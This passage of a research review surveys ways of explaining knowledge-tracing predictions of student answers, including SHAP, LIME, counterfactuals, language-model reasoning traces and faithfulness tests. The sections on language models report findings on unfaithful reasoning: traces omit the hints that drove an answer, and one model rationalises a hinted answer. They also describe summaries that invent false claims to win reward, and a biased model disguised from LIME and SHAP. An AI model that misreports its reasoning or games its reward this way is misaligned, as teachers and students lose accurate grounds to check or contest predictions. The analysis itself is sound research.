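LRP needs special rules for each type of layer, which makes it awkward to move from one network to another. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient and Generic Method for Interpreting Deep Learning based Knowledge Tracing*, used a simpler method called Gradient*Input. It multiplies each input by its gradient, the measure of sensitivity that Jain and Wallace compared with attention weights:

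attribution_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

Each past answer enters the network as a list of numbers, so its attribution is the sum of those numbers' attributions. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, and it works on any network with gradients.

They applied it to DKT, DKVMN, AKT, a network that represents skills as a graph, and one that uses convolutions, the sliding filters common in image recognition. The histories again had 15 answers. Deleting the five top-scored answers left about 57% of DKT's correct predictions still correct, while deleting five at random left about 95%. For the other four networks, deleting the top-scored answers left between 65% and 71% still correct.

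All five networks showed much the same pattern. Recent answers on the skill of the next question had the highest average attributions, ignoring sign, and older answers on other skills had the lowest. In AKT, these averages were about 0.036 and 0.005. An answer's age mattered much more if it was on the same skill. In DKT on the 2015 ASSISTments data, recent answers on the same skill averaged about 0.055 and old ones about 0.010, while for other skills the difference was only about 0.002.

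Wang and colleagues then removed all the old answers on other skills and ran the networks again. This took out 27% of the records in one data set and 37% in the other, but accuracy barely changed. DKVMN scored 0.734 on the 2015 data both with and without those answers. This result is better evidence for the rule than the averages are, because it doesn't depend on the attributions being right.

The rule gives teachers a useful global explanation of predictions from short histories, which depend mostly on the student's recent performance on the skill being tested. The rule may not hold for long histories. In a history of 15 questions, an "old" answer is at most 14 questions back. The averages are also per answer, and in AKT about seven old answers on other skills weigh as much as one recent answer on the same skill. If a student has hundreds of old answers, the prediction might still mostly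 reflect her general record, as Ding and Larson suspected happens in DKT.

### Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit fairly among the players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies them to predictions. It starts from a baseline, usually the average prediction, and measures how the prediction changes as the model receives each piece of information about the student.

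Suppose a model's baseline prediction is 0.60. It predicts 0.45 given only the student's recent accuracy, 0.50 given only the question's difficulty, and 0.30 given both. The total change from the baseline is −0.30, but the share attributed to recent accuracy depends on which fact is added first. SHAP averages that share over the possible orders.

| Order | Change due to recent accuracy | Change due to difficulty |
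|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, then difficulty | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 | 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 |
| Difficulty, then accuracy | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The shares always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which LRP's shares failed to do in the subtraction example. For a set F of features, the general formula is

share of i = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (|F| − |Z| − 1)! / |F|! ] × (f(Z with i) − f(Z))

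The sum runs over every subset Z that leaves out feature i, and |Z| is the number of features in Z. Computing it exactly takes four predictions for two features, as above, 8,192 for thirteen, and more than a quadrillion for 50 past answers, so SHAP has to approximate it for neural networks.

For models built on decision trees, a faster method called TreeSHAP gives exact values. Padi and colleagues use it on a tree model with 13 named features, such as the student's accuracy over the last ten questions. "Your recent accuracy lowered this prediction" is easier to discuss with a parent than scores for 200 separate answers. The tree model was also about as accurate as the deep models. Given only information that DKT also receives, it had an AUC of 0.717 on a cleaned version of the 2009 ASSISTments data, against 0.720 for the untuned deep models. But a school whose tutor runs on DKT can't use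 these explanations, because they describe a different model. One of the 13 features is also the time the student takes over the current question, which a tutor only knows once she has answered, so an explanation that uses this feature can describe a past result but not a forecast.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of one student's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Copies closer to the real record get more weight in the fit. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. With the four predictions above and equal weights, the coefficients are −0.175 and −0.125, the same as SHAP's. If the weights are instead 1 for the complete record, 0.5 for each record with one fact missing, and 0.1 for the empty record, the coefficients become −0.19 and −0.14. The person who sets up LIME chooses these weights, so the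 explanation depends partly on that choice. With more features, LIME also samples its copies at random, so the explanation can change between runs. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) uses both LIME and SHAP to explain predictions of student success.

Integrated gradients fix a problem with Gradient*Input. Suppose a prediction rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as an input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0.9 up to 1. At 1 the curve is flat, so Gradient*Input gives this input a score of zero, although without it the prediction would be 0.5. Integrated gradients instead average the slope along the whole path from a reference input x̂ to the real one:

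attribution_i = (x_i − x̂_i) × average over the path of ∂f/∂x_i

In the example, the slope is 0.8 for half the path and zero for the other half, so it averages 0.4, which equals the rise in the prediction. For a student's record, the halfway points on the path contain half an answer. Somebody also has to choose the reference, and an empty history gives different scores from an average student's history.

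### Counterfactual and causal explainers

A student who fails to advance may care less about shares than about what would have changed the result. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *KTCF*, search for a counterfactual explanation, a set of past wrong answers which, had they been right, would have led DKT to predict success. The search minimises

−log(prediction) + 0.1 × (number of changed answers) + 0.001 × (distance of their concepts from the target)

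The distance comes from an existing map of related concepts. The search is only allowed to change wrong answers into right ones, because advising a student to get something wrong would make no sense. Earlier general-purpose methods had no such rule, and half or more of their changes turned right answers into wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 200 histories from students with more than 45% wrong answers. It found a working counterfactual for 93% of them, but had to change about 50 answers on average, a quarter of the history. "You would have passed if 50 of your answers had been right" describes the model accurately but explains little. The result also depends on where the search begins, and the success rate fell to 72% and 69% with two of the five starting methods.

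Kim and colleagues convert the changed answers into a study plan. For one student whose target was telling leap years from other years, the plan covers odd and even numbers, remainders, calendar cycles, counting multiples and the target itself, and a teacher might well approve of it. But the student can only add new answers, not correct old ones, and the method never checks what DKT would predict after she adds them. Kim and colleagues also don't test whether she would then understand leap years, and leave a study with students to future work.

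Counterfactual explanations have been described as inherently causal, which is right in one sense. Changing an input and watching the output shows what causes the network's prediction, whereas a correlation between the two could have another source. The Genetic Causal Explainer (2023), which *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* lists among interpretable models, also looks for causes of a prediction. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates, and aims to avoid the spurious correlations that gradients and attention weights can pick up. Even if such a search finds what caused the prediction, that may not be why the student struggles.

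Some papers make claims about learning itself. Hong, Karbasi and Pottie (2025), in *Extracting Causal Relations in Deep Knowledge Tracing*, argue that DKT predicts well because it captures one-way prerequisite relations between concepts, not just two-way associations. They pruned a map of related exercises until it had no loops, trained DKT on matching parts of the ASSISTments data, and found that its predictions fitted this structure well. But courses teach topics in a set order, which could also produce a one-way pattern in the answers. In the pair of concepts that Yeung and Yeung examined, students who missed one usually missed the other, whichever came first.

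In *A Conceptual Model for End-to-End Causal Discovery in Knowledge Tracing*, Ashok Kumar, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a version of deep knowledge tracing (DKT) that learns an ordering of skills, and they call it a preliminary step. They entered it in a competition whose organisers had not released the true structure, so they couldn't examine which links it got wrong. The direct way to find out whether one skill helps with another is to teach the first to a randomly chosen half of the students and compare how the two halves do on the second.

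*Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?* (2023) uses counterfactual reasoning to estimate how much of a prediction comes directly from the question, regardless of what the student knows, and corrects the prediction by removing that part. The same idea would be useful in explanations. If almost everyone gets a question right, a prediction of 0.95 may depend very little on the student's past answers, and a ranked list of those answers would make them look more important than they were.

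### Missing answers

SHAP and LIME explain a prediction by estimating what the model would predict without some of its information. This is hard to do with a sequence of answers. Suppose a tutor moves students on from slopes only after three right answers in a row. If one of the three is deleted, the record shows a student who moved on after two. No such student exists in the training data, so the network's prediction for her may be erratic, and the explanation will attribute this to the deleted answer.

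An experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues in *A Survey of Static and Temporal Explainable Methods* may show this effect. On the 2009 ASSISTments data, removing answers at random lowered DKT's AUC by 0.058, but removing the most recent ones lowered it by only 0.011. If recent answers mattered most, the opposite would be expected, so they conclude that recency is a poor guide to importance. Another possible reason for the difference is that removing the most recent answers leaves an ordinary, shorter history, while random removal leaves gaps.

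The contribution attributed to a past answer depends on whether the answer is deleted or replaced. If a prediction is 0.70, deleting a right answer might lower it to 0.66, while marking that answer wrong might lower it to 0.50. The answer's contribution is then 0.04 compared with skipping the question, or 0.20 compared with getting it wrong. LRP avoids this ambiguity by using only the student's real history, but it has to rely on conventions like the one for gates.

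Redundant answers can make attribution scores misleading even when the model works well. For example, a network might predict 0.50 for a student with no right answers on slopes and 0.80 for a student with at least one. If a student has ten, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so a tool that removes answers one at a time would give each a score of zero. SHAP divides the 0.30 difference equally and gives each answer 0.03. An unrelated answer worth 0.05 would then top the list, although the slopes answers together contributed six times as much. Adding up the SHAP scores for each concept would help, and a dashboard could easily do this.

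Summary features overlap too. In Padi and colleagues' data, a student's accuracy over the last ten questions correlates with her longer-term accuracy at 0.57 to 0.70, so it matters how SHAP fills in a feature it treats as missing. It can draw a value from all students, or only from students who resemble this one in the features it keeps. Padi and colleagues describe this as roughly a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

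A model might use only recent accuracy, predicting 0.80 when it is high and 0.40 when it is low. If half of all students are in each group, the baseline, which is the average prediction, is 0.60. Suppose also that 90% of students with low overall accuracy have low recent accuracy. For a student who is low on both, the model predicts 0.40, and SHAP divides the difference from the baseline, −0.20, among the input features.

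| How SHAP fills in a missing feature | Share of recent accuracy | Share of overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From all students | −0.20 | 0 |
| From similar students | −0.12 | −0.08 |

The bottom row has these figures because low overall accuracy makes low recent accuracy likely, which by itself lowers the expected prediction to 0.44. That is reasonable as a description of students, but a student who based an appeal on these figures would spend part of her case defending her overall record, which the model never used.

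## Explanations written by language models

Mastery estimates, attention weights and attributions are numbers, and someone has to turn them into an explanation that a student or parent can use. A language model can write the explanation directly. In one design, a language model receives the student's record, writes out its reasoning and predicts her next answer. In another, one language model writes a short summary of what the student knows, and a second predicts from that summary without receiving the record.

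### ReasonKT

*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (Karbasi, 2026) proposes a model called ReasonKT. The model would write a chain of reasoning about the student's history and the next question, then give the probability of a right answer. In training, it would try many chains of reasoning, and reinforcement learning would make those that led to correct predictions more likely. Knowledge tracing suits this training because the student's next answer shows whether the prediction was right.

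Karbasi hasn't trained this version. The dissertation tests a simpler one that gives an existing language model the past questions, their concept tags and the results, and asks for a probability and a written reasoning trace. *MERIT* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model without further training, but adds a structured memory to help it reason.

The test covered ten students from each of three ASSISTments data sets, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each student.

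| ASSISTments data | Language model | Predictions | AUC | Accuracy | Lowest and highest AUC for one student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | o3 | 338 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.16, 0.72 |
| 2012 | gpt-4.1-mini | 1,058 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55, 0.75 |
| 2017 | gpt-4.1-mini | 1,052 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.49, 0.74 |

Elsewhere in the dissertation, DKT has AUCs of about 0.85, 0.74 and 0.71 on much larger samples of the same data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ReasonKT, because students' overall ability in mathematics doesn't help predict their answers when every student has as many right answers as wrong ones. That overall ability seems to be much of what DKT learns. Both language models date from April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

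The results vary a lot between students. For the student with an AUC of 0.16, o3 mostly gave higher probabilities to the questions she went on to miss than to those she got right, though this is based on only 20 predictions.

The traces are easy to follow. In one, o3 gives a student a 0.85 chance of solving −50 ÷ 5. It cites her two earlier right answers on multiplying and dividing integers and her overall record of three right out of five, and allows 15% for a slip. A teacher can check each of these facts against the record. Another trace flags a question that doesn't seem to match its concept tag, which DKT can't detect because it doesn't receive the question's text.

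The written explanation doesn't determine the predicted probability, however. For another student who also had two right answers on the concept, gpt-4.1-mini predicted 0.95. Neither trace explains why the allowance for a slip should be 15% or 5%. All four traces in the dissertation come from confident, correct predictions, though traces from wrong predictions would be more useful to a teacher.

### Whether the reasoning produced the prediction

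Karbasi describes the traces as "inspectable rather than automatically faithful". One reason for caution is that the example prompt lists the probability before the reasoning. Language models write from left to right, so if gpt-4.1-mini keeps to that order, it gives its prediction before it writes the reasoning, and the trace can't have influenced the prediction. o3 does reason before it answers, but in hidden text, and the trace in its answer is separate from that text.

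Putting the reasoning first would allow it to affect the prediction, but wouldn't ensure that it included the real cause. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites tests in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". It worked backwards from the 4 and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 that would give that answer.

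A student's record might contain a similar hint, such as a note from last year's teacher that she is weak at mathematics. Suppose the note lowers her prediction from 0.85 to 0.60, but the trace discusses only her answers on integers. She would then contest how those answers were judged instead of contesting the note. The problem also arises without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models could answer "yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?", so the reasoning behind at least one of the answers had to be wrong.

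Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a reasoning trace affects the model's final answer. They had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems, then restarted the model 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one trace, two steps with nearly the same wording both began by suggesting that there might be an error. One raised the chance of reaching the original answer from 52% to 94%, and the other had no effect. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline, but well below what was achievable.

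On easier problems, fewer of the traces contained any step that mattered to the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) also reports that traces affect answers more when a problem requires more computation. Predicting a student's next answer from five earlier ones may need little computation. If so, ReasonKT's traces could often be irrelevant to its predictions. Du and colleagues' method could test this directly by restarting the model after each sentence of a trace and recording how the probability changes.

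Rewarding correct predictions, as Karbasi proposes, may not make the traces more faithful. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models trained on outcomes often justify a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and gives examples in which a model trained with a different reward does mention it. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that measures of faithfulness for written explanations can disagree substantially, so it would also be hard to confirm an improvement with a single score.

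### Predicting from a summary alone

Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, take the record away from the model that makes the prediction. A writing model turns the student's answers into a summary, limited in most experiments to between 128 and 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A predicting model then receives only the summary and a new question. The two designs estimate different probabilities:

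ReasonKT: P(right | history, question, trace)

Language Bottleneck Model: P(right | summary, question)

ReasonKT can predict from the history without using its trace, but a Language Bottleneck Model predicts using only the information about the student in its summary. Two students with the same summary therefore get the same prediction on every question, however different their records are. The teacher's note from the earlier example could affect a prediction only by changing the summary, where the student could see the change.

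A teacher can also correct the summary and rerun the prediction. Berthon and van der Schaar simulated this by hiding all of a student's answers on one of four arithmetic operations. Adding one sentence about whether the student had mastered that operation raised accuracy from 0.749 to 0.791.

The guarantee covers only the step from summary to prediction. The model that writes the summary is as opaque as any other language model, so a student who reads that she is weak at subtraction can dispute the claim but can't find out which of her answers led to it.

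To train the writing model, Berthon and van der Schaar have it write five summaries of the same record and measure how accurately the predicting model answers 20 new questions from each one. Each summary's score depends on how it compares with the other four:

score = (accuracy − average accuracy of the five) / standard deviation of the five

If five summaries have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the best scores about 1.4 and the worst about −1.4. Training makes high-scoring summaries more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. On simulated students with three or more misconceptions, training raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4o without this training.

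### Accuracy against knowledge tracing

The tests used simulated students and records from two online mathematics platforms, Eedi and the Chinese platform that supplied the XES3G5M data. The method assumes that a student's knowledge stays constant, so Berthon and van der Schaar kept only single sittings of at least 34 questions. NeuralCDM, in the table, is a neural network that estimates a student's proficiency in each concept. The XES3G5M figures for the Language Bottleneck Models come from questions translated into English.

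| Model | Simulated students, accuracy | Eedi, accuracy | Eedi, AUC | XES3G5M, accuracy | XES3G5M, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| AKT | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| NeuralCDM | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 writes and predicts | 0.87 | 0.68 | – | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5 writes, trained Gemma predicts | – | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Students answered about 68% of the Eedi questions and 85% of the XES3G5M questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would match or beat GPT-5's accuracy on both datasets. AUC is more informative here. The version with a trained prediction model had a higher AUC than all the knowledge tracing and diagnosis models on Eedi and the third highest on XES3G5M.

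The ordinary networks had little training data, though, and ran on default settings. DKT's AUC of 0.57 on Eedi is far below its usual score. The results suggest that summaries can compete when a school has a few hundred students' records, but they are not evidence that summaries would compete on a large platform.

Berthon and van der Schaar also compared each language model with and without the summary step, and reported that the summary typically lowered accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. Their AUC figures show a larger drop, at least for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 0.76 on Eedi when it predicted from the full record and 0.67 when it predicted from its own summary. On XES3G5M, its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

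### Whether the summary is true of the student

For one simulated student, the table sets what she actually knows beside extracts from a trained writing model's summary and NeuralCDM's estimates.

| Operation | What the simulated student can do | Summary | NeuralCDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Mastered, but forgets to carry and fails with 6 | Excels | 0.59 |
| Subtraction | Mastered, but fails with negative numbers and with 6 | A weakness, especially with negative results | 0.53 |
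| Multiplication | Mastered, but fails with 6 | Excels, but has difficulty with 6 or 7 | 0.76 |
| Division | Not mastered | Consistently incorrect | 0.23 |

The summary correctly identifies the student's trouble with negative numbers and is nearly right about the number 6. A teacher could learn neither from NeuralCDM's four estimates. But the summary wrongly reports a difficulty with 7, and it says she "excels at addition" when she forgets to carry. A teacher could at least tell from NeuralCDM's estimate of 0.59 that something is wrong with her addition.

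Training doesn't seem to fix such errors. The writing model's accuracy rose during training, but the share of real misconceptions it found and the number of false ones it added didn't change significantly. In a separate experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar rewarded summaries for containing the word "misconception". The share containing it rose from under 80% to over 95%, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the misconception is real.

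Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, explain why a reward for prediction alone can permit false statements. Suppose a writing model invents the phrase "has always enjoyed mathematics" and adds it to the summary of every student with mostly right answers. The phrase raises the predicted chance of success for students who do tend to succeed, so accuracy may rise and training may reinforce the invention. Jeong and colleagues add a second reward that ties the summary to the history it came from. They tested it on scientific reading and dialogue, not on students' records.

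### How the predicting model interprets the words

The predicting model may interpret even a true summary differently than a teacher would. When GPT-5 wrote the summaries, accuracy on XES3G5M was 0.76 with GPT-5 also making the predictions and 0.83 with a trained Gemma model making them. Training on these students, who get 85% of all answers right, may have led Gemma to predict that someone who "struggles with fractions" will still get most fractions questions right. A teacher reading the same phrase would probably expect the student to do worse.

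There is some evidence that the summaries are not a code that only one model can use. When GPT-4o wrote them for the simulated students, four other models predicted from them with accuracies from 0.72 to 0.82, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o itself. But GPT-4o had not been trained to write these summaries. Training a writing model to suit one particular predicting model rewards wording for its effect on that model.

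Berthon and van der Schaar limit this with a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) shows why some pressure toward ordinary language matters. In one variant of its system, a second component used the explanation's word probabilities, and the training no longer rewarded normal language. By the third round of training, the model produced no readable text. That system was built for checking claims, and it was tied much less closely to ordinary language than a Language Bottleneck Model is. Schools could check more directly by having a teacher reword a summary without changing its meaning, then seeing whether the predictions change.

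### Cost and where the records go

*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of using knowledge tracing networks and language models to make 40 predictions a year for each of 100,000 students on Eedi's platform. The networks cost less than $2 in total, and the language models cost between $1,230 and $24,741. The networks were also more accurate, at 72% to 73%. Without training for the task, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored between 59% and 67%.

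GPT-4o-mini's $2,322 comes to about two cents per student, though the difference in cost is huge as a ratio. Those models answered only "yes" or "no", so written reasoning would cost more. Language Bottleneck Models took about 23 minutes on average for a test on the Eedi data, while a knowledge tracing network took two and a half minutes to train and run, though on different hardware.

Using o3 or GPT-5 also means sending students' answers to OpenAI. A school could avoid this by running an open model such as Gemma on its own machines, as Berthon and van der Schaar did in some tests. But on simulated students, the larger untrained Gemma model was less accurate than GPT-5 (0.78 against 0.87) and attributed more misconceptions to students who didn't have them.

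## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Researchers have no record of what actually drove a model's prediction, so they test explanations indirectly. They delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see how the prediction changes, or they train a new model without those inputs. They also generate the explanation again under slightly different conditions to see whether it stays the same.

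### Deleting the top-ranked answers

Suppose DKT predicts a 0.75 chance that a student will answer the next fractions question correctly, and an explanation ranks her 20 past answers by how much each one raised that prediction. A tester deletes the top three, runs the network again and gets 0.55. Deleting three random answers instead, over many trials, gives an average of 0.72. Deleting the top-ranked answers lowered the prediction by 0.20, compared with 0.03 for random ones, so the explanation seems to have identified answers that mattered to the prediction. The tester then repeats this for many students.

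The test needs random deletions for comparison, because removing almost anything from a record changes the prediction a little. It is also safer to delete answers with positive scores and answers with negative scores in separate runs, because their effects can cancel out. If one answer raised the prediction by 0.15 and another lowered it by 0.15, deleting both may change nothing, even though the explanation was right about each.

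*A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* includes a small test of this kind on DKT, using the 2009 ASSISTments data. It first applies relevance propagation (LRP), LIME and SHAP to the same two students, each with a sequence of 25 answers. LRP's scores change gradually from one question to the next, while LIME spreads the credit more evenly and SHAP concentrates it on the current questions.

The survey then deletes up to ten answers in the order given by LRP or LIME, or at random. It does not include SHAP in this test. The network's output falls fastest with LIME's order and levels off after about six deletions. With LRP's order, it stays close to the random curve for the first four deletions, then falls faster. All three curves have nearly met by the tenth deletion, so the test can distinguish the methods only when few answers have been deleted.

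This is weak evidence that LIME explains DKT better. The survey describes gaps of one to two units between curves that are supposed to plot predicted probabilities, which is impossible. It also places the LIME curve above the random one at first, then describes the random curve as staying above both other curves. The comparison ends with the question of which method is closest to reality, which the experiment can't establish.

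Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Survey of Static and Temporal Explainable Methods and Their Applications*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained four networks on two ASSISTments datasets, from 2009 (325,637 answers) and 2017 (942,816 answers). For each student, they removed the answers that an explanation ranked highest and measured how far the network's AUC fell without retraining. The table shows the drop in AUC for three of the networks. GKT is a network that represents concepts as a graph. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that works on any model, and TimeSHAP adapts it to sequences. Occlusion scores each answer by blanking it out and rerunning the network.

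| How the removed answers were chosen | DKT, 2009 | DKT, 2017 | GKT, 2009 | GKT, 2017 | AKT, 2009 | AKT, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.058 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| Attention weights | – | – | – | – | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| Occlusion | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.169 | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.034 | 0.134 | 0.089 |
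| TimeSHAP | 0.170 | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Every method did better than chance, but none was best throughout. Occlusion was the best method for DKT on the 2017 data but hardly better than random on the 2009 data. By AUC on the 2009 data, TimeSHAP was slightly ahead of KernelSHAP for DKT, and LIME was slightly ahead of it for GKT. Li and colleagues name KernelSHAP as the best method for every network on that data, but this is true only by their other measure, the rise in the network's loss. Two further methods, designed for data that change over time, mostly did worse than the general-purpose ones. A school therefore can't assume that an explainer that did well on another network will do well on its own.

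The deletion test also can't show why removing answers has little effect. For GKT on the 2017 data, no method lowered the AUC by more than 0.034. The explanations may all have been poor, or the network may have had so many interchangeable answers to use that losing a few made no difference.

Falls in AUC are also an indirect measure of what a network used. Suppose a network relies heavily on one lucky guess by a student. An explanation that correctly ranks that guess first would lead the tester to delete it, and the network's predictions would improve, so the explanation would score lower even though it was right. Measuring the change in the prediction itself, as in the fractions example, avoids this.

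The AKT columns contain one of the few direct tests of attention weights in knowledge tracing. Removing the answers with the largest weights harmed AKT's predictions about two to three times as much as removing random ones, but less than removing the answers KernelSHAP ranked highest. So the weights carry some information about which answers AKT uses.

Li and colleagues are more critical of attention, based on one student whom AKT gave a 0.98 chance of success. AKT's attention weights fell almost entirely on her latest answer, while KernelSHAP attributed the prediction to several answers on the same concept. But this student can't be typical, because if AKT's weights simply favored recent answers, removing the top-weighted answers would have lowered the AUC as little as removing the most recent ones did, only 0.010 on the 2009 data.

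They also cite the explanation's agreement with educational theory as a point in KernelSHAP's favour. That agreement makes the explanation plausible, but the network's predictions may not follow the theory. The deletion results are a better reason to prefer KernelSHAP.

### Retraining without the top-ranked inputs

A prediction may change after a deletion because information was lost or because the gap in the record is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of this unfamiliarity on a network that classifies photographs. The network classified 76.7% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% once a random 90% of the pixels were blanked out. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the altered photographs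 rather than the missing information.

Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every example in the training and test data.
2. Blank out the inputs that the explanation ranks highest in each example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data and measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen inputs and compare.

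If a ranking is good, removing its top inputs should reduce the retrained model's accuracy more than removing random ones. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless inputs were gone. When they tested rankings on photographs, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random.

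Retraining creates a new problem, because the model being tested is no longer the one the explanation describes. Suppose students' results depend on their recent accuracy, but a badly trained model relies on the time of day. A faithful explanation of that model ranks the time of day first. When someone removes that input and trains a new model, the new model uses recent accuracy and predicts well, so the faithful explanation fails the test. A fixed list with recent accuracy at the top would pass, even though nobody examined the model to write it.

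Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that this can happen. In their example there are two inputs, each a coin flip, and the outcome always equals the first. They replace a ranking that reveals which input the explanation treats as important with one that always puts the first input on top. The replacement contains no information about the model, yet it gets the better score, because a new model trained without the first input can only guess the outcome.

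They found the same effect in practice. Blurring an explanation of a photograph can't add information about the network, but one kind of blurring improved the test result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred explanations mark compact patches, and removing a patch lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. In a test on pictures of birds, half the pixels were removed without using the network to choose them. Accuracy after retraining was 0.71 when the removed pixels were chosen at random and 0.28 when they formed a single rectangle.

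The pattern of removal seems to matter for student records too. In Li and colleagues' experiments, which didn't use retraining, deleting scattered answers at random hurt DKT's performance far more than deleting the most recent ones. An explainer that picks scattered answers might therefore look more faithful than one that picks consecutive answers. A fairer comparison would delete random answers in the same pattern as the explainer's choices, so if the explainer picked five consecutive answers, the comparison would delete a random run of five.

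Redundant answers are still a problem, because a retrained model may lose no accuracy until all the interchangeable ones are removed. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing inputs in several stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would reveal a group of redundant answers.

### Repeating the explanation

A stability test compares how different explanations rank the inputs, without deleting any. To get a second ranking, the tester either retrains the model, using a different sample of students or a different random start, or explains the same model with another method. The usual measure is a rank correlation like the one Jain and Wallace used, where 1 means identical orders.

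The meaning of a low correlation between two explanations depends on what the tester changed. If the model is unchanged and LIME's random sampling produces two different explanations of the same prediction, the fault lies in the explanation method. If the tester retrained the model, the two versions may rely on different inputs, and each explanation may be right about its own version. A student still has reason to object if the grounds for holding her back depend on the random starting point of training.

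A high correlation between explanations shows that they are stable, but they may still misrepresent the model. A program that ranked recent accuracy first and difficulty second for every model would score a perfect 1. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research establishing that stability and fidelity are separate properties, so testers have to measure both.

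In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test in education of whether explanation methods agree. They trained networks to predict whether students would succeed in five massive open online courses, then explained the predictions for 100 students per course with five methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two methods that look for small changes to a student's record that would affect the prediction. All five methods explained the same networks' predictions for the same students, so any disagreement had to come from the methods. They scaled every importance score from 0 to 1 to make the scores comparable.

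The methods disagreed about which features mattered, and the choice of method affected the explanation more than the choice of course did. LIME differed most from the others. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, a thesis that reprints the study, adds that most earlier work in education had used a single explanation method. That work therefore couldn't have revealed this disagreement.

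Disagreement doesn't prove that any method is wrong, because the methods measure slightly different things. An input can contribute heavily to a prediction without being the one whose change would most easily reverse it. Swamy and colleagues also compared the explanations with known prerequisites in the curriculum. This comparison helps only a little, because a network can predict success without using those prerequisites, in which case a faithful explanation would leave them out.

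Explanation methods also differ in tests outside education. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP was generally more stable than LIME for individual cases. DiCE, a method that looks for counterfactuals, was close to a random explainer on one data set.

LIME and SHAP can also agree and both be wrong, because both test the model on altered records that may not resemble any real student's. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites a demonstration that a developer can exploit this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations from both methods. The model only has to give unbiased predictions for the unrealistic records, and can still give biased ones for real people.

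### Boosted trees with 13 named features

In September 2026, Padi and colleagues published the most complete test so far in knowledge tracing. They retrained their model without the top-ranked inputs and also measured stability. The model is a set of boosted decision trees rather than a deep network, with up to 300 small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Its inputs are 13 named features, such as the difficulty of the question, the student's past accuracy on the skill and the time since the student last practised it. That is still too many trees for a person to follow, so the study uses TreeSHAP to explain the model post hoc.

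The researchers used about 2.57 million answers by 18,022 students from the 2012 ASSISTments data, and 241,212 answers by 2,062 students from the 2009 data after cleaning. In each run, they trained on 70% of the students, used 10% for checks during training, and tested on the other 20%. They measured a feature's importance as its average absolute SHAP score over up to 5,000 answers.

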